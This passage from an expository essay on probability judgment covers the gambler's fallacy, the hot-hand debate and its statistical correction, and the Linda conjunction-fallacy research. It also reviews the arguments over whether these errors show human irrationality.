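Romain Espinosa, reviewing Hong and Feldman's plan, noted that the error in this example is only one point. He suggested using smaller samples, where the same mistake produces a larger error. With five children, the right answer would be 110.

Many of these problems, including the one about hospitals, come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on representativeness. The first direct replication, which appeared in 2024, was preregistered, used 623 people recruited online, and reproduced the original results for eight of nine problems. The results therefore appear reliable, but, as with the birth-order problem, repeating a question in its original wording can't show why people answer as they do.

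Evidence from outside the laboratory avoids the problem of wording. In 2016 the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported that American asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to alternate their decisions more than the cases warranted. A judge who had just granted asylum was less likely to grant it to the next applicant, and an umpire who had just called a strike was less likely to call another on a similar pitch. Professionals who think several approvals in a row are improbable may start to expect a refusal, and so may see a borderline case as one to refuse. The tendency was stronger after longer runs, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. But an average application may also look worse right after an excellent one, and the researchers could not completely rule out this effect.

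### The hot hand in basketball

If people underestimate how many runs chance produces, they should see meaning in runs that are due to chance. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky used this idea to explain the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In their survey, 91% of fans held this belief. On average, they thought a player's chance of scoring was nearly 20 percentage points higher after a hit than after a miss.

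This looks like the reverse of the gambler's fallacy, because the fans expect a run to continue. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, favor an explanation based on a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, which derives both beliefs from the law of small numbers. In the model, people treat random events as if they were cards drawn from a small deck and not put back. If the deck has five heads and five tails, then after three heads, five of the seven remaining cards are tails, so tails seems due. This applies when people are sure the coin is fair, but they are less sure how good a basketball player is today. Three hits in a row seem very unlikely for an ordinary shooter, so they conclude that the player is unusually good today and expect more hits.

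To test whether the hot hand was real, Gilovich and colleagues had 26 college players shoot from a distance where each would make about half of their shots. Most took 100 shots, moving after each one. There were no defenders who could guard a player more closely after a run of hits. On average, players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Players and coaches never accepted this, and for decades psychologists cited their refusal as further evidence of how strong the illusion was.

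### A mistake in the standard

Gilovich and colleagues assumed that a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would, on average, score equally often after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved this wrong. Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed three times. Someone writes down each toss that follows a head, then calculates what share of the written tosses were heads.

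| Sequence | Tosses written down | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have at least one toss to write down. The average share of heads in those six is:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%

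Earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Across the whole table, four of the eight written tosses are heads, or half. The average share is lower because every sequence gets the same weight, however many tosses it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than THT, which contributes a single tail. Heads that follow heads tend to be concentrated in fewer sequences than tails that follow heads, so averaging by sequence gives the tails too much weight.

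Gilovich and colleagues did the same thing when they calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged across players. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer but grows with the length of the run. If someone takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of hitting each one, their shooting percentage is expected to be 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. A difference near zero was therefore evidence for the hot hand, although it had looked like evidence against it.

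Miller and Sanjurjo reanalyzed the original data, correcting for each player's shooting percentage and number of shots. The average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7, and was positive for 19 of the 25 players who had both kinds of streak. For comparison, the gap between the best and the median three-point shooters in the NBA was 12 percentage points in the 2015–16 season. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared each player's results with every possible reordering of the same hits and misses, a method that the bias doesn't affect, and reached the same conclusion.

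The supposed illusion of the hot hand was thus partly the researchers' own. No one noticed the error in the 1985 test for thirty years, although Tversky was an expert on mistaken intuitions about sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo found that nearly all the researchers and students they talked to expected the share of heads to equal one-half.

### How large is the hot hand?

Miller and Sanjurjo also report corrected results for other experiments and for the NBA's three-point contest, where players shoot without defenders.

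| Players | Shots per player | Corrected difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympic players, repeating the 1985 experiment | 40 | 18 |
| College players, 1985 | 100 for most | 13 |
| 33 players in the NBA three-point contest | 100 or more | 8 |
| Six players, 1979 | 540 | 7 |
| Eight players, 2014 | over 900 | 4 |

All five results are positive, but the difference shrinks as the number of shots per player rises. Short sequences measure a player's streaks less precisely and need larger corrections, so the true effect may be closer to the lower figures. But the two longest experiments had only 14 players in total. Miller and Sanjurjo regard all the estimates as conservative, because some players will have made three shots in a row by luck, without being hot, which dilutes the measured effect.

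Real games are harder to interpret. *The Hot Hand and Its Effect on the NBA* (McNair, Margolin and colleagues, 2020) found no hot hand during play and only weak evidence of one in free throws. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) reports that, over two seasons, the league as a whole shot worse than expected after consecutive hits, although some players showed strong evidence of a hot hand. Opponents have good reason to guard a hot player more closely, which could hide a real effect. A player facing a weak defender might also score several times in a row without having a hot hand. Some earlier studies found that the drop after consecutive hits disappeared once they partly controlled for the defense and the difficulty of the shot.

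The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), considers two of the 1985 paper's three main findings still valid: people see streaks even in random sequences, and fans greatly overestimate the size of the hot hand. The fans' estimate of nearly 20 percentage points was for the effect of a single shot, which is a much weaker sign of a hot hand than three in a row. When Miller and Sanjurjo defined a streak in the 1985 data as two or more hits or misses, the corrected difference was only about 5 points. The hot hand exists, as fans believed, but they probably overestimated how much one shot reveals about it.

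### Defenses of the gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy may be less foolish than it looks. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that it reflects people's experience, since they only ever see finite series of tosses. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the pattern HHHT appears at least once 75% of the time, while HHHH appears only 48% of the time. Both appear 1.06 times on average, but the appearances of HHHH come in bunches, since five heads in a row contain it twice. People who remember only whether a pattern appeared in each series will therefore remember HHHT from more of them.

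The coin-toss table suggests a similar explanation. Suppose someone watches many short sequences, notes how often heads follows heads in each, and gives every sequence equal weight. They will conclude that heads is followed by heads less than half the time. Miller and Sanjurjo propose that this could help the gambler's fallacy persist. In both cases, people would be generalizing from real observations while ignoring how often a pattern occurred or how many tosses they had seen.

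These arguments explain how sensible people could come to hold this belief, but they don't justify betting on it. After a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, the next toss is equally likely to complete HHHH or HHHT, however often each has appeared in earlier stretches of 20 tosses. A gambler who counts every toss that follows three heads, pooling all the sequences instead of averaging the proportions from each, will find tails about half the time.

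The philosopher Kevin Dorst offers a defense based on uncertainty about the process. People often don't know whether successive events are independent, and some processes do tend to alternate. With cards dealt from a single deck, for example, each red card makes the next card more likely to be black. Dorst models people who follow Bayes' rule but start out unsure whether a process tends to switch, continue or do neither. When they observe a process that does neither, they tend to rule out the streaky possibilities faster than the alternating ones. So for a while they expect too many switches, on average, even though their reasoning contains no mistake.

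This defense works best for unfamiliar processes and depends on which possibilities people consider at the start. If they are uncertain only about whether a roulette wheel favors one color, a long run of red should make them expect more red, not black. The defense doesn't apply to gamblers who accept that the wheel is fair and that each spin is independent of the last, but still think black is more likely after a run of red.

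## The conjunction fallacy and the Linda problem

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. People who are uncertain how a process works can reasonably hold many different expectations about it, but their uncertainty doesn't justify this judgment. The fallacy breaks the conjunction rule, so it is an error by the coherence standard whatever the true probabilities are.

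The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. But 85% of 142 students chose the feminist bank teller as more likely.

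### From subtle tests to obvious ones

Tversky and Kahneman began with a less obvious version, in which people ranked statements about Linda by probability. In the indirect test, one group's list included "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement" as separate statements, while another group's list included only the combination, so nobody could compare "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller". In the direct test, everyone ranked these three statements and five others about different jobs and activities.

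The rankings in the direct test were almost the same, although the researchers had expected people to notice the overlap and correct themselves. Among students with no training in statistics, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4 in both tests, where 1 is the most probable. In the direct test, 89% of these students broke the rule, compared with 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken statistics and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science.

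Another group ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class. Their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people see the overlap.

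| Version | People | Favored the feminist bank teller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate from 1 to 9, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

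They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65%. In interviews, students generally accepted the conjunction rule but had not treated it as decisive, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

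Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems, like those in their earlier experiments, to produce errors. However, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, more representative problems reduce overconfidence but do not seem to reduce the conjunction fallacy.

### Physicians, forecasters and novels

Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions and asked them to rank several symptoms by how likely the patient was to have them. One case described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of physicians ranked a combination such as "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers pointed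 out the error to another group of 24 physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

The study of forecasters was an indirect test. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professionals, estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations.

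These answers can't both be right, but no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked. This would be an effect of availability, like the effect of naming missing causes in a fault tree. Detailed scenarios are a risky basis for forecasts because each added step makes a scenario less likely to come true but can make it easier to believe.

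Availability can produce the same error in judgments of frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and asked others how many have N as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N as its sixth letter, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with N in sixth place. "Ing" words are easier to think of. In one minute, students listed an average of 6.4 of them, compared with 2.9 words with N in sixth place.

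### Does "probable" mean probable?

Linda's description is irrelevant if only the conjunction rule matters, but people normally expect the information they are given to be relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that people therefore give "probable" a meaning that makes the description useful, such as "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". In that sense, the feminist bank teller could be the better answer.

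To test this, they gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asked them to explain "probability" as if to someone who did not know the German word. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation. Only 7 of the 39 explanations the students gave were mathematical.

However, the most common explanation was "possibility", which doesn't justify their answer, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, then she could be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman had pointed out that the conjunction rule also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, including possibility theory. A reading such as "credible story" does more to excuse the answer.

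In a second experiment, some students rated how typical Linda was of each category before judging probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that the typicality question would give students a use for the description, and that students would not expect to be asked the same thing twice. Students should then be more likely to take "probability" in its mathematical sense. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud while answering.

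This shows that the error depends heavily on context, but attribute substitution could also explain the result, because someone who has just judged typicality separately may notice that probability is a different question. The students' comments also suggest that many obeyed the rule for another reason. Of the 16 who thought aloud and ranked the feminist bank teller last, 7 said that a feminist could not be a bank teller, and only 5 mentioned that one category includes the other.

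Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When the Linda problem was posed as a choice between bets, 56% still chose the worse one. Tversky and Kahneman also had 260 students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones, about half of them for real money. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. RGRRR is a better choice than GRGRRR, because it appears whenever GRGRRR does. But 65% of those playing for money chose GRGRRR, which has a larger share of greens and so looks more like what the die would produce.

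Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite Macdonald's objection that people may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. On that reading, GRGRRR is the better bet, because the probability of getting two greens and four reds in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls. This might explain some of the choices, but when Tversky and Kahneman showed another 88 students the arguments for the two sequences, 76% accepted the correct argument.

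Later research on betting suggests that the wording explains only part of the original error rate. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that the rate typically falls to between 10% and 50% when people bet, or when they choose among "A", "A and B" and "A but not B". Payment may help too. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) lists an experiment by Charness and colleagues among those that reduced the error, but also cites one in which neither money nor feedback helped unless the researchers simplified the problem.

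### Does "bank teller" mean "not a feminist"?

A person who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may think "bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist. If so, choosing "feminist bank teller" does not violate the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in several ways. After the physicians had ranked the symptoms, the researchers asked 62 of them how they had interpreted a symptom, and 60 said they had taken it to be one of the patient's symptoms rather than her only one. In another study, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the Wimbledon final than to lose the first set. The researchers then showed a different group of students possible set-by-set results and asked which ones fitted each statement. Nearly all of them counted "Borg will lose the first set" as true whether or not he went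 on to win. This shows that people can understand the statement correctly, but not that the people who ranked the outcomes had done so.

With Linda, the misreading is more common. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed several attempts to prevent it, which had mixed results. When Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that Linda "may or may not be active" in the movement and asked about her life in ten years' time, the error rate fell from 75% to 21%. When Morier and Borgida added "a bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list, the rate was 77%, compared with 80% without it. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who had broken the conjunction rule, 16 had read it as intended, so only 26% of the whole group had clearly committed the fallacy.

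That figure is probably the fairest to people in a direct comparison, although it relies on their memory of what they were thinking. The misreading can't easily explain the forecasters' answers, because the people who estimated the chance of a diplomatic break never saw a version that mentioned Poland.

*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* makes a different argument, that mentioning the feminist movement could suggest Linda is still politically active. She may have changed since her student days, and the researchers might know whether she has. This inference could justify higher estimates from a group that sees only "feminist bank teller", but it doesn't justify preferring that answer in a direct comparison. However likely Linda is to be a feminist bank teller, she is at least as likely to be a bank teller.

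### How many of 100 women?

People who judge both categories make the error much less often when asked for a count instead of a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second answer was higher for 65% of the students. When students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each category, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

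Hertwig and Gigerenzer found the same with Linda. When they asked how many of 200 women like her were bank tellers, feminists, or both, none of 20 students in one study and 3 of 23 in another broke the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that frequency questions reduce errors because mentioning a definite number of people helps others see that one group is part of another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the reason was that "how many" has a clearer meaning than "probability". To compare these explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked about frequency without saying how many women there were, and the error rate was only 16%. When they instead described 200 women, said that Linda was one of them chosen at random, and asked for probabilities, the rate was 67%. The results favor Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, but they estimate that about 30 points of the usual 70-point difference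 between the probability and frequency versions arises because people normally rank probabilities but estimate frequencies.

Frequencies help much less when each person judges only one category. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the question about words in a novel both ways. Separate groups estimated, on average, that 425 of 2,000 words ended in "ing" and that 212 had N in sixth place. When one group judged both, the averages were 282 and 457, and only 26% of people broke the conjunction rule. Kahneman and Tversky reported a similar difference with Linda in 1996. They argued that seeing both categories alerts people to a rule they don't otherwise use, so separate groups better show how people normally judge. Hertwig replied that separate groups can give strange results, and that the "and" in "bank tellers and active feminists" is ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues", for example,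 doesn't mean that every guest was both.

### Rivals design an experiment together

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments in which separate groups each judged how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read as "bank tellers plus feminists". He predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction effect, but Kahneman disagreed.

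They also described James, a talented and rebellious child of unmarried artists, who left college to learn crafts in Asia. People estimated how many of 100 men like him were artists, how many were Republicans, and how many were both.

Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main comparison in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. The tables give the average estimates out of 100. "Other items" are additional categories people judged along with the one being tested.

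**Linda**

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, one other item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, no other items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, five other items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication, no other items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

**James**

| Experiment | Republicans | Republicans "and" artists | Republicans "and are" artists |
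| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, one other item | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| 2, no other items | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| 3, five other items | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| Replication, no other items | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

In the original experiments with Linda, the clearer wording removed the effect only when people judged a single category. Kahneman, who had not expected this, suggested that judging one item alone encourages careful thought, while judging it alongside others encourages people to compare stereotypes. Hertwig pointed out that the other items in experiment 3 had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combination about the same. The effect could therefore depend on which other items the researchers happened to choose.

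The replication used only the Linda item, and both wordings still produced a clear effect. This counts against Hertwig's prediction, because "and are" should have given a lower number than "and" if ambiguity were the cause, and it did not. Ambiguity could explain the "and" result on its own, since the average would rise to 18.8 if about a fifth of people had counted all the feminists as well as the bank tellers. The replication also counts against Kahneman's explanation of experiment 2, because people were again judging one category in isolation.

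For James, the replication found no effect with either wording. The estimates for the combination were slightly, but not significantly, lower than the estimate for Republicans, as the rule requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James resembles an artist less strongly than Linda resembles a feminist. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. They also thought Republicans were more common among men like James than bank tellers were among women like Linda. Earlier research found that the error is most common when one part of the combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely.

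The conjunction fallacy persists in the Linda problem even with counts and clearer wording, but it doesn't appear for every description that contrasts a likely trait with an unlikely one. Researchers who rely only on the Linda problem may overestimate how general the fallacy is.

### Why does the added detail help?

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people commit the fallacy because adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description a better match for Linda. Many other psychologists have suggested that people average the probabilities of the two parts. If "feminist" seems 80% likely and "bank teller" 5%, any average of the two is higher than 5%.

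Averaging doesn't easily explain some of the 1983 results. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, but 48% of students thought a runner was more likely to run a fast second half and finish a mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging also takes no account of how the parts are related. In one problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, the rate fell to 29%, although the separate probabilities had not changed. The problem describes no personality, so similarity to a stereotype can't explain the error either. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to the causal link between age and heart attacks.

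Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed that people respond to confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of a statement. Suppose that 2% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, but that among women who fit her description, the figures are 1% and 0.6%. The description then lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller.

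| | All women her age | Women like Linda | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank teller | 2% | 1% | Halved |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.2% | 0.6% | Tripled |

The description lowers the probability of "bank teller" and raises that of "feminist bank teller", though "bank teller" is still more probable. Crupi and colleagues propose that people correctly sense which statement the evidence supports more, then give that as the answer to a question about probability. They still consider the answer a fallacy. Their account is close to the definition of representativeness as a likelihood ratio, but it also covers the heart attack problem, because a man's heart attack is evidence about his own age and not about another man's.

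Confirmation and averaging make different predictions about details that are probable but unrelated to the evidence. Linda almost certainly owns a pair of shoes, but her interest in social justice doesn't make that any more likely. If people average, they should commit the fallacy even more often with "a bank teller who owns a pair of shoes" than with "a feminist bank teller", whereas if they go by confirmation, the shoes shouldn't lead them to commit it at all. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, varied the added detail's probability separately from how strongly the evidence confirmed it. They showed that averaging, random error and many other explanations predict more errors as the detail becomes more probable, but the results of all four of their studies favored confirmation.

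Some researchers doubt that confirmation causes the error. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) describes three experiments that tested the conditions Crupi and colleagues set out, and concludes that those conditions have at best a weak influence on whether people commit the fallacy. Defenders of the account dispute this interpretation and have added new data.

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern offer an explanation that makes the answer look more sensible. They argue that people judge statements as guesses, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as probable. Someone who guesses that a stranger's age is between 0 and 110 will be right, but the guess is useless. In their model:

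value of a guess = probability × J^(share of the possibilities that it rules out)

J is at least 1, and is larger for people who care more about being informative. Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which gives four possibilities. "Bank teller" rules out two of them, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose their probabilities are 5% and 4%. If J is 1, only probability counts, so "bank teller" scores higher. If J is 4, "bank teller" scores 0.05 × 4^0.5 = 0.10 and "feminist bank teller" scores 0.04 × 4^0.75 = 0.11, so the more specific guess is better.

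This account also predicts that a more probable detail should be more tempting, which seems to conflict with the results of Tentori and colleagues. Its defenders could reply that a detail adds information only if it helps answer the question people have in mind. For example, knowing that Linda owns shoes doesn't help someone who wonders what became of her. But the account would then need an independent way to identify the question people have in mind.

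Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar idea in 1983. They agreed that "feminist bank teller" could be a good answer to "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", but rejected this as a full explanation because people make the same error when they bet or give numerical estimates. A winning bet pays no more for a more informative statement, and when people estimate how many of 100 women are feminist bank tellers, the category's specificity gives them no reason to raise the number. The guessing account can explain these errors only if people judge how good a guess would be even when that is not the question. That would be another case of attribute substitution, in which people substitute the quality of a guess, rather than resemblance, for probability.

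## Whether the errors show irrationality

Someone can break a rule of probability, as most people do with Linda, without being irrational. Getting from the errors to irrationality takes an argument with four premises:

1. Probability theory is the right standard for judging how likely things are.
2. The experiments test whether people meet that standard.
3. People's answers depart from it systematically, and not only through random slips.
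4. Reasoning that systematically departs from the right standard is to that extent irrational.

Researchers have reproduced enough of the errors that few critics reject the third premise outright. Most of the dispute is about the other three.

### Does a single event have a probability?

Gigerenzer argued against the first premise by defending the frequentist view that a probability is the relative frequency of one kind of event within a larger class. A frequentist can say what proportion of 50-year-old pub owners in Bavaria die each year, but not how probable it is that a particular owner will die. *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, 2002) explains that, on this view, no answer about Linda can violate probability theory, because she is a single person.

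Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this view is far too restrictive, since many of the most important questions in people's lives are about unique events. They also pointed out that people can compare two probabilities without giving either a number. Most people would call it true, not meaningless, to say that a particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year. The Linda problem requires only this kind of comparison.

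Samuels and colleagues add that if questions about single events are meaningless, giving a number would still be a mistake, because people should refuse to answer, as they would refuse to answer "Is Linda taller than?". This objection is weaker, because someone asked a meaningless question may sensibly answer a similar question that has meaning, such as how many women like Linda are bank tellers.

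The frequentist argument doesn't apply to many of the errors, because people also misjudge frequencies. For example, they misjudge how many names are in a list, on how many days a hospital records mostly boys, and how many of 100 women like Linda are feminist bank tellers.

Gigerenzer also argued that there are often several reasonable ways to apply probability theory to a problem, each with its own correct answer. This is a good argument about base rates, as the case of Steve the librarian shows, but it doesn't apply to the conjunction rule, which holds whatever probabilities one starts with.

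### Can intuition supply the standard?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on their intuitions about particular cases.
2. Philosophers build the theory by finding the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions.
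3. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way.
4. The two theories must therefore match, so the underlying ability can't be faulty.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but compared these mistakes to slips of the tongue, because a tired speaker can say something ungrammatical and still know the language.

Stich argues that Cohen's comparison with language undermines Cohen's own position. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in their underlying ability to reason, Cohen has to say whose reasoning is the standard. If each person's own reasoning is the standard, a stupid inference is acceptable as long as it comes naturally to the person making it. If the majority's reasoning is the standard, ignoring regression to the mean is probably correct,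 because most people seem to do it. Stich thinks people actually defer to experts, and that many who at first find regression counterintuitive learn to distrust their first reaction.

Cohen was right that a standard of rationality needs some support from people's own judgment. The students and physicians Tversky and Kahneman questioned generally accepted the conjunction rule, but many other students found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

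### What incoherence costs

One could also judge reasoning by its results. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) contrasts theories that require people to follow certain rules with theories that define good reasoning as reasoning that tends to produce true or useful beliefs. The conjunction fallacy breaks a rule, but under the second kind of theory it matters whether the fallacy also makes people's beliefs less accurate.

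Judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts does show irrationality, at least slightly, by a result that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 20% chance that she is a bank teller. We can score each estimate by its squared distance from the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so a lower total is better. The table compares this person with someone who says 30% for both.

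| The truth about Linda | Score for 40% and 20% | Score for 30% and 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| Bank teller but not a feminist | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| Not a bank teller | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

The coherent estimates do better whatever the truth is. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set does better in this way.

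This is a good reason to care about coherence, but the loss can be tiny. Someone who puts the chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller at 2% and the chance that she is a bank teller at 1% has committed the fallacy. If Linda is not a bank teller, that person is still far more accurate than someone who says 50% and 60%, which is coherent. People's incoherence therefore reveals little about their accuracy, and most experiments on the conjunction fallacy had no true answer to compare the estimates with.

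### Described problems and learning from experience

The second premise is false for any task where people answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. Samuels and colleagues quote a possible example, a problem that Casscells and colleagues gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. In the problem, a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it has "a false positive rate of 5%". What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease?

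Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is at most 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 18% of the Harvard group gave an answer close to this, and 45% said 95%. But 95% is correct for anyone who takes "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false. People with medical training should know the term, but the answer alone doesn't show whether they misunderstood it or ignored the base rate.

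The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem with counts, and 76% of people got it right. Their version also explained that 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, so some of the improvement may come from that clarification. They compared several versions and thought that asking for the answer as a frequency helped most, followed closely by giving the information as frequencies.

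Lejarraga and Hertwig question the tasks more broadly. They coded 604 experiments, including those covered in Peterson and Beach's optimistic review and those in Kahneman and Tversky's first four papers, to see whether participants had a chance to learn.

| | Reviewed by Peterson and Beach (1967) | Kahneman and Tversky (1971–1973) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 163 | 30 |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
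| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |

Researchers paid participants about equally often in the two groups of studies, so payment can't explain why the groups reached such different conclusions. Researchers who later studied base rates and the conjunction fallacy mostly copied Kahneman and Tversky's method. Lejarraga and Hertwig think the method spread partly because short written problems are cheap and easy to run.

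The method also greatly affects the results. In an experiment by Armstrong and Spaniol, 160 adults learned about medical screening tests either by reading the statistics or by watching a slideshow of representative patients, one after another. The readers' errors were about five times as large as the viewers'. In a similar comparison by Schulze and Hertwig, 18% of answers were correct after a description and 79% after experience.

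Experience is not always so helpful. Gluck and Bower's participants still neglected the base rate after diagnosing imaginary patients with feedback. Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge that people who learn from experience often give rare events too little weight, partly because a small sample may not include any. The researchers also made sure that the cases in the slideshow were representative, which ordinary life does not do. Someone who learns about causes of death from newspaper stories sees many cases, but they are a very unusual sample.

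The second premise is therefore true in a limited form. Written problems test how well people handle statistics that someone else has described, as patients and jurors often must, but not how well people judge things they have watched for years. Many of the more pessimistic claims about the human mind did not account for this difference.

### When memory is a good guide

In his later work, Gigerenzer mainly challenges the fourth premise. His alternative standard is ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people use it. A heuristic that fails on some problems may still be useful if those problems are rare.

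The best case for availability comes from research on memory. In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler asked when it would be useful for a memory to come to mind. They examined two years of *New York Times* headlines, along with speech to children and a record of who had sent Anderson email. In the headlines, they checked how often each word had appeared in the previous 100 days and how recently, then whether it appeared the next day. Words that had appeared often were more likely to appear again. The odds fell with the time since a word's last appearance, roughly in this way:

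odds that the word appears = A × (days since it last appeared)^(−d)

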